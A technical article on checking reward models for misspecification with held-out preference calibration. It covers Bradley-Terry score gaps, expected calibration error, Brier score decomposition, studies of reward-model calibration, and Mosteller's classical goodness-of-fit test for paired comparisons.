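# Diagnosing misspecified reward models with held-out preference calibration checks

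## What a reward model predicts and how a held-out calibration check works

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's response to a prompt with a single number. Developers train it on human comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The model replaces human judges, especially in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure in which developers adjust a language model so that its responses score higher. Human judgments affect this adjustment only through the scores, so errors in the reward model can end up in the language model.

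Under the assumption behind most reward models, the difference between two responses' scores determines the share of people who should prefer one to the other. A held-out calibration check compares these predicted shares with human votes on prompts the model was not trained on. The two can disagree because there was too little training data, or because the form of the model does not match the process that produced the votes. Statisticians call the second problem misspecification, and more data of the same kind does not remove it.

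### From comparisons to scores

Each training example for a reward model consists of a prompt, the response that an annotator chose, and the response that the annotator rejected. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that developers ask for comparisons instead of scores because a rater may be confident about which of two responses is safer or more accurate without knowing whether either deserves 7.3 or 8.1. The rejected response can come from the same language model as the chosen one, an earlier version, a generator built to produce bad answers, or human writers. Zhao warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the reward model may learn formatting and coarse refusals but little about subtle truthfulness. If the two responses are nearly alike, the labels become noisy and expensive.

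Unlike a problem in a mathematics dataset, a pair of responses has no single correct label. Annotators work from instructions, under time pressure, and with their own cultural backgrounds, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two reasonable annotators may disagree. Each pair therefore has a vote share, the fraction of a population of annotators who prefer one response to the other, and a single label is the preference of one annotator drawn from that population.

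The standard bridge from votes to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from its original form: every item has a positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength is e raised to the power of a score r, the formula becomes

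P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. Score gaps of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give probabilities of 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. Reversing the sign of a gap subtracts its probability from 1, so a gap of −1 gives 0.27. The inverse of σ converts a vote share p back into a score gap of log(p / (1 − p)), which is about 2.20 for a share of 0.9 and about 0.85 for a share of 0.7.

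The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt does not change any predicted probability, because the 5 cancels in the subtraction. Zhao proves this for a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary for each prompt separately. A score of 4 for a poem and a score of 2 for an answer about tax law therefore do not show that the poem is the better response. Because comparisons determine only the gaps within a prompt, a calibration check can test only those gaps. Doubling every score preserves the ranking of the responses but changes a predicted probability of 0.73 to 0.88.

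To build the model itself, developers usually take a language model and attach a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into one number. For each labelled pair, the training loss is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the chosen response leads by 1, the loss is 0.31, and if it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31. At a lead of 2 the loss falls only to 0.13, but at a deficit of 2 it rises to 2.13. Widening the gap therefore lowers the loss slightly when the gap agrees with the vote and raises it much more when it doesn't. If 90 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, the average loss over their votes is 0.41 when A leads by 1, 0.33 when it leads by 2.20, and 0.42 when it leads by 4. The average is lowest at 2.20, where the predicted probability equals the vote share of 0.9. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates the general result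 that expected log loss reaches its minimum only at the true probabilities. This is why a score gap can be read as a predicted vote share.

Real training departs from this ideal because many pairs have only one vote. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap in favour of the chosen response grows, however large the gap already is. Guo and colleagues saw the consequence in image and document classifiers. Once a network had classified almost all of its training examples correctly, it could still lower its loss by raising its confidence, and its confidence on new examples came to exceed its accuracy. According to Lambert, the usual precaution with reward models is to go through the training data only once. The training pairs cannot be used to tell whether that is enough in a given case, because the model has already fitted them.

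### Running the check

The check begins before training, when the developer sets aside whole prompts, with all their comparisons, rather than individual pairs. Suppose people compared three responses to one prompt, A with B, B with C and A with C. If the first two comparisons are used for training and the third for testing, the model has already learned scores for A and C on that prompt, so its success on the third pair is weak evidence of how it will do on new prompts.

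For each held-out pair, the developer lists the two responses in random order, subtracts the second response's score from the first's, and applies the logistic function to the difference. The result is the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first response. The model is calibrated if, among all pairs with the same predicted probability p, annotators prefer the first response a fraction p of the time. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that report their own uncertainty, requires this to hold for every p between 0 and 1.

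Calibration in this sense applies only to pairs. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) defines a family of calibration conditions, from pairs up to complete rankings, and proves that calibration on pairs does not guarantee calibration on complete rankings. In its counterexample, all six orderings of three items are equally common, but the model assigns a probability of 1/3 to one ordering, 1/3 to its reverse, and 1/12 to each of the other four. The model's pairwise probabilities are all one half, which is correct, but its probability for every complete ranking is wrong.

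Exact repeats of a predicted probability are rare, so the developer groups the predictions into bins, often ten bins of width 0.1. Each bin yields an average prediction and an observed frequency, the fraction of votes in that bin that went to the first response. Here is an invented example with five bins and 1,000 pairs:

| Predicted range | Pairs | Average prediction | Observed frequency | Distance |
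|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 100 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 200 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 200 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 100 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.10 |

A reliability diagram plots the fourth column against the third. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, apart from scatter where there are few votes. In this example the points lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, which is the pattern of an overconfident model. Its gaps are too wide, so its predictions are further from one half than the true shares. As Guo and colleagues caution, the diagram does not show how many pairs each point represents, so a plot of the bin counts should accompany it.

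The expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the diagram into one number. It is the average distance between prediction and observation, with each bin weighted by its share of the pairs:

ECE = Σ (pairs in bin / all pairs) × |observed frequency − average prediction|.

For the table above this gives 0.01 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.04. The model is off by 0.10 at both ends, where its predictions are most confident, but the 400 near-even pairs with no error lower the weighted average. The result also depends on the choice of bins, because pairs with different predictions share a bin and errors in opposite directions can cancel inside it. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, note that this cancellation biases the measured calibration error downwards.

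Published figures often come from a variant of this procedure. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on everyday human interactions with AI systems, converts the score margin between chosen and rejected responses to a confidence with σ(a × margin + b), a method called Platt scaling. It fits a and b on half of the evaluation data and measures ECE on the other half, reporting 2.76% for its own model and 8.81% for ArmoRM-Llama3-8B. Splitting the data is sound practice, because a fit tested on its own data looks better than it is. But the fitted a rescales every margin by the same factor, so a model whose raw margins were all twice as large as they should be would get the same ECE as a model whose margins were right. Testing whether the raw margins give the right probabilities under the Bradley-Terry formula requires computing ECE before any such rescaling.

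### Why the order must be random

Preference datasets usually store the winning response in a fixed position. If the check uses the data in that order, with the winner always first, every label is 1. The observed frequency is then 1 in every bin, and a model that correctly predicts a share of 0.7 looks underconfident by 0.3. An alternative is to plot the model's confidence in the higher-scoring response against how often that response wins. This confidence is never below 0.5, so the diagram shows only half the range.

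In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) trained reward models on pairs of movement sequences, mostly from simulated robots. Their data always listed the preferred sequence second, so every label was 1. They explain that their reliability diagrams cover only half of the probability line.

Ordering the two responses in each pair by coin flip solves the problem. If the flip swaps them, the prediction p becomes 1 − p and a vote of 1 becomes a vote of 0. For a model that scores each response separately, the left half of the resulting diagram mirrors the right half, apart from chance variation, so showing only half the range need not lose much. But letting the votes decide the order distorts the check, and the distortion is harder to notice when the order follows the majority vote. Suppose the population splits exactly evenly on a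 pair, and we collect three votes and put the majority's choice first. The first response then gets two thirds of the votes or all of them, 0.75 on average, so a correct prediction of 0.5 looks badly wrong.

### The Brier score and its parts

ECE measures only whether predictions match frequencies on average. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over individual votes, where p is the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first response, and y is 1 if they did and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and a model that predicts 0.5 for everything scores 0.25. Like log loss, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that no prediction does better in expectation than the true probability.

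It splits into three parts, in a form that Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) derive in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* for proper scoring rules in general:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

The calibration error is the average squared distance between each prediction and the observed frequency among pairs with that prediction. ECE uses the same distances without squaring them. Resolution is the variance of those observed frequencies around the overall frequency. It is high when the model's predictions separate pairs with different vote shares, and zero when the model gives every pair the same probability. Uncertainty is the variance of the votes. When the two responses in each pair are in random order, half the votes go to the first response in the long run, so this term is 0.25 for any model.

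A model with good resolution offsets part of that 0.25. No model can remove the part that comes from split votes on individual pairs, where a pair with vote share q contributes q(1 − q). Charpentier and Fernandes Machado therefore also write the score as calibration error plus grouping loss plus irreducible uncertainty. Grouping loss is the resolution a model loses by giving the same prediction to pairs with different vote shares. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) credits DeGroot and Fienberg with showing in 1983 that proper scoring rules in general divide into a calibration part and a remainder.

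The split also shows the effect of mistakenly listing the winner first in every pair. Swapping the two responses in a pair leaves (p − y)² unchanged, so the total Brier score is the same whether the winner is always first or the order is random. But when the winner is always first, the votes don't vary, so uncertainty and resolution are both zero and the calibration term equals the whole score.

### A model with no calibration error that is wrong on every pair

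Suppose that the vote share for the higher-scoring response is 0.9 on half of the held-out pairs and 0.5 on the other half, and that the reward model predicts 0.7 for all of them. Annotators choose the higher-scoring response (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.7 of the time, which matches the prediction. If the responses in each pair are put in random order, some predictions become 0.3, and the true shares for those pairs are 0.1 and 0.5, which average 0.3. Every point therefore lies on the diagonal and ECE is zero, even though the prediction is off by 0.2 on every pair. The model gives every pair a score gap of 0.85, while the true shares correspond to a gap of 2.20 on half of the pairs and no gap on the rest.

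The Brier score does register the fault. It comes to 0.21, against 0.17 for a model that predicts the true shares, and the difference of 0.04 is the grouping loss, the square of 0.2. Two further models make the comparison sharper:

| Prediction on 0.9 pairs / 0.5 pairs | Error on each | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.5 (the true shares) | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.170 |
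| 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.210 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.4 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.95 / 0.6 | 0.05 / 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.08 | 0.176 |

Three of the four models have an ECE of zero, including one that carries no information. The model in the last row is overconfident and has the worst ECE, but its predictions are closer to the truth on every pair than those of the model that always predicts 0.7. Choosing between these two by ECE would therefore select the model with the worse predictions.

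*Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) credits Murphy and Winkler with observing in 1977 that calibration among cases with the same prediction does not rule out errors in subgroups of those cases. In a medical example from Perez-Lebel and colleagues, a calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, but everyone in one subgroup has cancer and only 20% of another do.

Rescaling the scores cannot repair such a model, because any function maps 0.7 to a single number, while the correct predictions take two different values. Another feature that separates the pairs, such as the topic of the prompt, would help diagnose the fault. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use such features to divide cases with the same prediction into regions, then compare the observed frequencies. If a group at 0.7 consists of a region at 0.6 and a region at 0.8, the difference sets a lower bound on the grouping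 loss. It is only a lower bound because the method does not detect differences within a region. The Brier score alone does not reveal the fault to someone who lacks the true shares, since 0.21 could also be the best possible score on pairs where people split 70 to 30.

### Three faults and three views

A reward model can score the better response higher but get the strength of the preference wrong, with a gap between the scores that implies too large or too small a majority. It can also fail to capture disagreement between annotators, either by predicting the same share for a question that divides people and a question on which they agree, or by combining groups with opposed tastes into one score. Preferences can also be circular, so that people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of single scores can reproduce this pattern, because A would have to score higher than itself, yet a calibration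 check can fail to detect it.

There are three views on how to look for these faults. The first is that held-out calibration is a good test, because a score gap predicts how often people will prefer one response to another, and that number can be checked against fresh votes. The second is that averages over bins hide too much, so one has to test the structure of the Bradley-Terry model directly, for instance by checking whether any set of scores fits people's choices among several responses to the same prompt. The third is that the exact probabilities don't matter, because developers use a reward model to pick better responses over worse ones, which only requires the ranking to be right.

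## The case for calibration as a test of reward models

Reinforcement learning raises the language model's average score, which depends on the distances between scores as well as their order. Suppose a language model can give a cautious answer that always scores 1, or take a risk that yields an excellent response scoring 3 half the time and a bad one scoring −2 the other half. The risky policy averages 0.5, so training favours caution. If the reward model gave the excellent response a 5 instead, the three responses would keep their order, but the risky policy would average 1.5 and training would favour it. Developers can use held-out votes to tell these two reward models apart, because the first implies that 88% of annotators prefer the excellent response to the cautious one and the second implies 98%.

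RLHF usually also penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point, with a weight λ on the penalty. The best trade-off between score and penalty has an exact form, which *RewardUQ* uses to read scores off a trained language model:

score = λ × log(new probability of the response / original probability) + a constant for the prompt.

For two responses to the same prompt, the constant cancels, so a score gap of g multiplies the odds of producing the first response rather than the second by e^(g/λ). When λ is 0.5, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 7.4 and a gap of 2 by 55. Doubling λ offsets an error that doubles every gap, but no single value of λ offsets an error that stretches some gaps more than others.

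A single vote doesn't show how strongly the annotator prefers one response over the other. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. These choices don't show which preference is stronger. The Bradley-Terry model infers strength from agreement among annotators, treating wide agreement as a large gap between the two responses' scores. Developers can check those gaps without new annotation because they already hold out comparisons to measure accuracy, the fraction of votes in which the higher-scoring response won.

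Accuracy depends only on which response the model scores higher. On pairs where 70% of annotators prefer the same response, a model that always scores that response higher has an accuracy of 70%, whether it predicts that 70% or 95% of annotators prefer it. Accuracy is also hard to interpret alone, because a perfect model on divisive pairs and a poor model on easy pairs can both reach 70%. Comparing accuracy with the model's average confidence helps to distinguish these cases.

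### An early test at Anthropic

The early example is Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their reward models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, are now outdated, but their argument from calibration is still the standard one. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two responses at each turn. For one dataset they picked the more helpful and honest response, and for the other they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response. For the calibration study, the researchers held out 35% of the comparisons instead of their usual 5% to get better statistics.

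"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" plots reward models' accuracy against the score gap between the two responses, along with the logistic curve that a calibrated model would follow. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve very closely. Models trained on a mixture of helpful and harmless data were slightly underconfident, meaning that annotators preferred the higher-scoring response a little more often than the score gaps implied.

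Bai and colleagues concluded from this that if the scores are calibrated, a rise in average score during reinforcement learning predicts how often people will prefer the new language model to the old one. They convert one unit of score to about 174 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons. They expect this to hold only if the users resemble the crowdworkers and the scores stay within the range of the calibration study. The second condition matters in practice because they also found significant failures once reinforcement learning pushed scores much higher.

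The calibration check also depends on how the researchers built the dataset. Annotators could mark how strongly they preferred a response, and the researchers dropped every comparison with the weakest marking. If 40 of 100 annotators clearly prefer A, 10 clearly prefer B, and the other 50 split evenly with the weakest marking, A gets 65% of all votes but 80% of the votes that survive the filter. A model calibrated on the surviving votes predicts 80%, which will match a held-out set filtered the same way.

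Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy falls when both responses score highly. They name three causes: good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contains few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. The third cause is not a fault in the model. If the typical score gap in such pairs is 0.4, a calibrated model should be right only 60% of the time, whereas an accuracy of 52% would point to a model that no longer distinguishes the better response. Unlike accuracy alone, a calibration check restricted to high-scoring pairs can separate an expected drop in accuracy from a fault in the model.

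The same models were well calibrated on held-out data similar to their training data, but they were confidently wrong on a few comparisons from a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In each of the three worst cases, the reward model scored a polished but misleading response far above one that admitted ignorance. The researchers had written the worst example by hand, whereas the training data contained only responses from language models.

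### Accuracy and calibration on unfamiliar text

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured what happens when the text changes. Their reward model was a DeBERTa model from the OpenAssistant project, small and old by the standards of 2026, so the numbers are of historical interest. The test data came from Summarize From Feedback, a collection of human comparisons between summaries, in which the prompt is the text to summarise. They translated the prompts, the summaries or both from English into French, German and Spanish, one language at a time, and averaged the results:

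| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by nearly seven points and worsened calibration. Translating only the prompts lowered accuracy by two points but improved calibration, apparently because the model's confidence fell by more than its accuracy did. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, average confidence was about 87% on the English data, 86% with translated summaries and 81% with translated prompts.

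ECE was similar across the three languages, between 19.2% and 20.5%, when only the summaries were translated. However, the labels came from people who had compared the English versions, so a translation that spoiled the better summary would count as an error by the reward model.

LeVine and colleagues varied the size of the shift by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random with increasing probability. When they corrupted the responses slightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so calibration got worse. When they corrupted them heavily, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. They caution that the human labels may no longer apply to such heavily corrupted text.

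Good calibration under heavy corruption doesn't show that a reward model is sound, since a model with almost no resolution can also have a low ECE. Even with completely random prompts, accuracy and confidence fell less than the researchers expected, which suggests that the model largely ignored the source text when judging summaries. ECE hardly changed, so a calibration check would have missed this weakness.

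### Calibration in recent evaluations

More recent work often reports ECE next to accuracy. *RewardUQ* tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset with labels from GPT-4, and considered only settings with an ECE below 0.05. It then tested the trained models on RewardBench, a public benchmark of chosen and rejected responses. ECE stayed below 0.1 for the two model sizes it examined closely, 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The predictions of smaller models clustered around one half, and the few further away were slightly overconfident. *RewardUQ* also attributed the diminishing returns from larger models on its main ranking to greater overconfidence.

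*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on RewardBench for three models with 32 billion parameters. The baseline had an accuracy of 69.6% and an ECE of 26.7%. A model trained to predict a distribution over quality grades had an accuracy of 81.0% and an ECE of 10.6%, and a refined version had 90.9% and 5.2%. Accuracy and calibration improved together, but this ECE is calculated by grouping the grades into bad, normal and good and comparing their probabilities with verified labels. It is therefore not comparable to an ECE for the probability that one response beats another.

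### From pairs to rankings

A developer who generates several responses and keeps the best one needs more than correct predictions about pairs. Thies and colleagues work out how the possible calibration requirements relate. Full-ranking calibration requires that, among all cases where the model predicted the same probability distribution over orderings, each ordering occurs as often as predicted. Calibration on subsets requires the same for the order of any k items, which for k = 2 means pairs. Top-k calibration requires it for which k items come first and in what order.

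Full-ranking calibration implies both subset calibration and top-k calibration, but neither of these implies the other or full-ranking calibration. A model that is miscalibrated on pairs therefore can't be calibrated on full rankings, so Thies and colleagues recommend testing pairs first and moving to longer rankings only if the result is acceptable. Another reason to start with pairs is that with many items, each ordering has a tiny probability, so ECE is near zero almost regardless of the model's quality.

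Each condition also has a weaker version, which groups cases by the probability of one outcome alone. Their example is a weather forecaster who gives sun, rain and snow probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on some days and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 on others. If it rains on 20% of the first group of days and 40% of the second, and the groups are equally large, the 30% forecast for rain is right on average but wrong for each group. When there are only two outcomes, the two versions are equivalent, because the probability of one outcome determines the probability of the other.

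A standard reward model cannot make the exact mistake in the counterexample by Thies and colleagues, where every pairwise probability is right but the probability of every complete ranking is wrong. The usual way to turn scores into rankings is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry by picking the first item with probability proportional to e^score and repeating the step with the remaining items. If every pairwise probability is one half, the scores are equal and each of the six orderings of three items has probability 1/6.

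A reward model can be perfectly calibrated on pairs and still mispredict which of three responses annotators like best. Suppose one third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them C, B, A, and one twelfth choose each of the four remaining orderings. Every pair splits evenly, so a reward model that gives all three responses equal scores is perfectly calibrated on pairs. It predicts that each response is the favourite of one third of annotators, but A and C are each the favourite of 5/12 and B of only 1/6. The model predicts twice B's actual share of first places because B is a compromise between two opposed camps, which rarely rank it first.

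Thies and colleagues then measured top-1 calibration for the Bradley-Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Each prompt has four responses, one of them correct. They computed the probability that each response is the best, pooled these probabilities over all prompts and positions, sorted them into ten bins and compared the probabilities in each bin with how often those responses were correct. They left out the "Ties" category, where several answers can be correct, and two models whose training method gives scores with a different meaning. Their printed formula divides each raw score by the sum of the four, which would give the last response a probability of −0.5 if the scores were 2, 1, 0 and −1. Anyone repeating the study would need to exponentiate the Bradley-Terry scores first, which gives probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.

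Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest with the overall leaderboard score, but some models still did well on one measure and less well on the other. Among the categories, it was strongest for Focus, which tests whether a response addresses the question, and for Safety. It was weakest for Math and for Precise IF, which tests whether a response obeys exact constraints. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies by degrees in Focus and Safety, whereas a small slip in Math or Precise IF makes a response wrong, so confidence is a weaker guide to correctness there.

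Part of the correlation is arithmetic. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one response and is right on a fraction a of the prompts has an ECE of (1 − a)/2 under this procedure, which is 0.20 at an accuracy of 60% and 0.10 at 80%. Among extremely confident models, accuracy therefore determines ECE. At the opposite extreme, a model that gives every response a probability of 0.25 has an ECE of zero but no skill. Calibration adds information about models between these extremes.

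### Correct answers and votes

A more basic objection is that RewardBench 2's labels mark the correct answer, while a Bradley-Terry score gap predicts how people vote. Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer a correct solution to a flawed one and 30% overlook the flaw. A reward model that predicts 0.7 matches the annotators exactly, but it looks underconfident by 0.3 when measured against a label that always favours the correct solution. A model that predicts 0.99 looks almost perfect against that label, even though it is wrong about the votes. The correlation that Thies and colleagues found is therefore evidence about calibration to correctness, not about whether score gaps match vote shares.

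Some uses require a probability of correctness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single Bradley-Terry score cannot be interpreted as a probability, and that decisions such as blocking an unsafe response or passing a question to a stronger model need an additional layer that converts scores into calibrated probabilities. A developer could fit that layer to correctness labels without learning anything about preference strength.

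Testing calibration against vote shares requires human votes. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, provides 16,038 human preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare responses from different language models. It also includes 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses labeled for verifiable correctness. Computing ECE separately on the two parts would show how far a reward model's calibration to human votes differs from its calibration to correctness.

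Votes can also serve as a training target. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses calibration on pairs as its central criterion for learning a set of reward functions from annotators' disagreements.

### Repairing the probabilities of open reward models

Calibrated vote shares are also needed outside reinforcement learning. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked how many annotations an expert must inspect to tell a careful annotator from one who often guesses. Pairs that divide people evenly are useless for this, because even a careful annotator's votes on them look random. The researchers therefore needed a vote share for every pair, which they estimated for two datasets using open reward models with 7 and 27 billion parameters. Because such models may be overconfident, the researchers did not use the raw probabilities.

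Instead they applied histogram binning. They took half of each dataset, sorted the pairs by predicted probability and divided them into 30 bins of roughly 1,300 pairs each. They then replaced every prediction in a bin with the fraction of its labels that favoured the first response. For both models, the new probabilities matched the labels in the other half of the data better than the raw ones did. The binning hadn't used that half, but the reward models might have seen some of its pairs in training.

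An uncorrected error in the predicted vote shares could have led to far too few inspections. In the analysis by Liu and colleagues, the information in an inspected pair depends on c = 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p is the vote share for the first response and q is the chance that the expert prefers it. The number of inspections needed for a given precision grows as 1/c². If the expert votes like everyone else, q equals p, so a share of 0.95 gives c = 0.81 and a share of 0.7 gives c = 0.16. Someone who trusted a prediction of 0.95 when the true share was 0.7 would plan for about one twenty-sixth of the inspections required. With corrected probabilities, Liu and colleagues estimated that three of their four datasets required between 100 and 500 inspections per annotator, even under optimistic assumptions. It is disputed whether the same kind of correction would change a language model trained on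 the scores, and defenders of the ranking view doubt that it would.

Binning can also produce probabilities that no set of scores could generate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case, so A must beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Probabilities corrected with a table of bins need not follow this rule. Suppose the raw score gaps are 2 from A to B, 2 from B to C and therefore 4 from A to C, which gives predictions of 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98. If the table changes 0.88 to 0.75 and 0.98 to 0.80, no three scores can reproduce the corrected values. This does not prove that the votes on A, B and C violate the Bradley-Terry model, because each bin averages over many unrelated pairs. Testing for a violation requires repeated votes on all three pairs.

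## The case for testing the structure of the preference model

A calibration check groups predictions by size, regardless of which pairs belong to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if three responses are compared in pairs, the vote shares for two of the pairs determine the share for the third. A reward model can pass the check even when people's votes break this constraint on every prompt.

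Suppose a developer has two equally common kinds of prompt, each with three responses, and people have compared all three pairs:

| Pair | True share, first kind | True share, second kind | Prediction for both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| B over C | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| A over C | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

No three scores can reproduce either set of true shares. On the first kind of prompt, scores that give 0.75 for A over B and for B over C must give 0.90 for A over C, but the true share is 0.75. On the second, scores that give 0.61 for the first two pairs must give 0.71 for A over C, but the true share is 0.89. The likelihood fit gives the same scores for both kinds, with a gap of 0.76 from A to B and from B to C. It therefore predicts 0.68 for A over B and for B over C, and 0.82 for A over C. These predictions equal the true shares averaged over the two kinds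 of prompt, so ECE is zero.

The number of constraints grows quickly with the number of responses. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that k items have k(k−1)/2 pairwise probabilities, but the model has only k−1 free parameters. Four responses have six vote shares but only three free score gaps, which leaves three constraints. Ten responses have 45 shares and nine free gaps, which leaves 36. Psychometricians, who study how to measure judgments and abilities, have had a test of these constraints since 1951.

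### Thurstone's model

That test was built for an older model related to the Bradley-Terry model. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that an object makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it. The impressions follow a normal distribution around the object's position on a scale, and the judge picks whichever object makes the stronger impression at that moment.

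Thurstone worked out five versions with different assumptions about the spread of the impressions. Case V, the simplest, gives every object the same standard deviation and every pair the same correlation. The difference between two impressions then has the same spread for every pair, and if that spread is the unit of the scale,

P(A over B) = Φ(S(A) − S(B)),

where S is an object's position and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. As Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, sets out, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with a normal curve in place of the logistic one.

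The choice of curve makes little difference. If A is preferred to B with a share of 0.75, and B to C with the same share, Case V implies a share of 0.91 for A over C, and Bradley-Terry implies 0.90. The more important assumption is one both models share, that distances add up, so the gap from A to C equals the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C.

### Mosteller's test

Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons*, gave a goodness-of-fit test for this assumption. The test converts the observed vote shares to distances with the inverse of Φ, averages those distances to find each object's position, and converts the positions back into fitted shares. It then measures how far the fitted shares are from the observed ones.

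A raw difference between shares is awkward to judge, because chance variation depends on the share itself. With n votes, an observed share has a variance of p(1−p)/n, which is largest at one half and small near 0 or 1. Mosteller used a transformation due to the statistician R. A. Fisher that removes this dependence:

θ = arcsin(√p).

The slope of this function is 1/(2√(p(1−p))), so multiplying the variance of the share by the squared slope cancels p(1−p) and leaves 1/(4n). That is in squared radians. In squared degrees it is 821/n. Dividing each squared difference between angles by this variance and summing over all pairs gives the test statistic:

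χ² = (n/821) × Σ (fitted angle − observed angle)².

For example, suppose 100 people vote on a pair, the fitted share is 0.70 and the observed share is 0.60. The angles are 56.8° and 50.8°, and their squared difference of about 36 adds 4.4 to the statistic.

If the model is true and the votes are independent, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution. For k responses, its degrees of freedom equal the number of constraints, (k−1)(k−2)/2. Four responses give three degrees of freedom, and the statistic then exceeds 7.8 by chance only 5% of the time. One pair with a discrepancy like the one above would not be enough to reject the model, but two would. Two responses give no degrees of freedom, so the model always fits perfectly.

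If 100 people vote on each pair and the observed shares equal the true ones, the test flags both kinds of prompt in the opening table. The statistic is 8.3 for the first kind and 7.9 for the second, and the 5% threshold is 3.8 because three responses leave one degree of freedom. With 40 votes per pair, the statistics fall to 3.3 and 3.2, and the test flags neither.

Mosteller illustrated the test with the 1948 season of baseball's American League, in which each pair of the eight teams played about 22 games. The statistic was 14.78 with 21 degrees of freedom, and chance alone would produce a larger value more than 80% of the time.

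Passing such a test is weak evidence when there are few votes, as Mosteller showed for three objects that are close together on the scale. With 48 votes per pair, moving one pair's vote share 0.125 away from the value consistent with the model raises the chance of rejection only from 5% to 16%. Raising that chance to about 84% takes nine times as many votes, or 432 per pair.

More votes do not help detect every fault. Mosteller described the test as very poor at detecting departures from the normal curve, though he considered these unimportant. It can also miss a single object whose impressions vary much more than the others', if that object lies near the middle of the scale. Allowing each object its own standard deviation would address this, but the model then has 2k−2 parameters for k objects, which leaves no constraints to test with fewer than five objects. If the correlations can vary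 too, there are more parameters than shares, and Mosteller called the problem hopeless.

### When the same people judge several pairs

The chi-square calculation treats all votes as independent. Bock (1958) argued in *Remarks on the Test of Significance for the Method of Paired Comparisons* that they are not independent when the same people judge several pairs, because people differ in their preferences. If a sample includes too many people who like A, A's observed share rises against both B and C. The model can fit both errors by raising A's score, so the fitted shares stay close to the observed ones. The remaining discrepancies are smaller than independent votes would produce, so the test accepts Case V too easily.

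An extreme case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose every annotator ranks three responses and votes on all three pairs accordingly, with all six rankings equally common. Each annotator then casts either one or two of the votes A over B, B over C, and C over A, so the count has a variance of 1/4. If the votes were independent coin flips, the count could be anything from 0 to 3, with a variance of 3/4.

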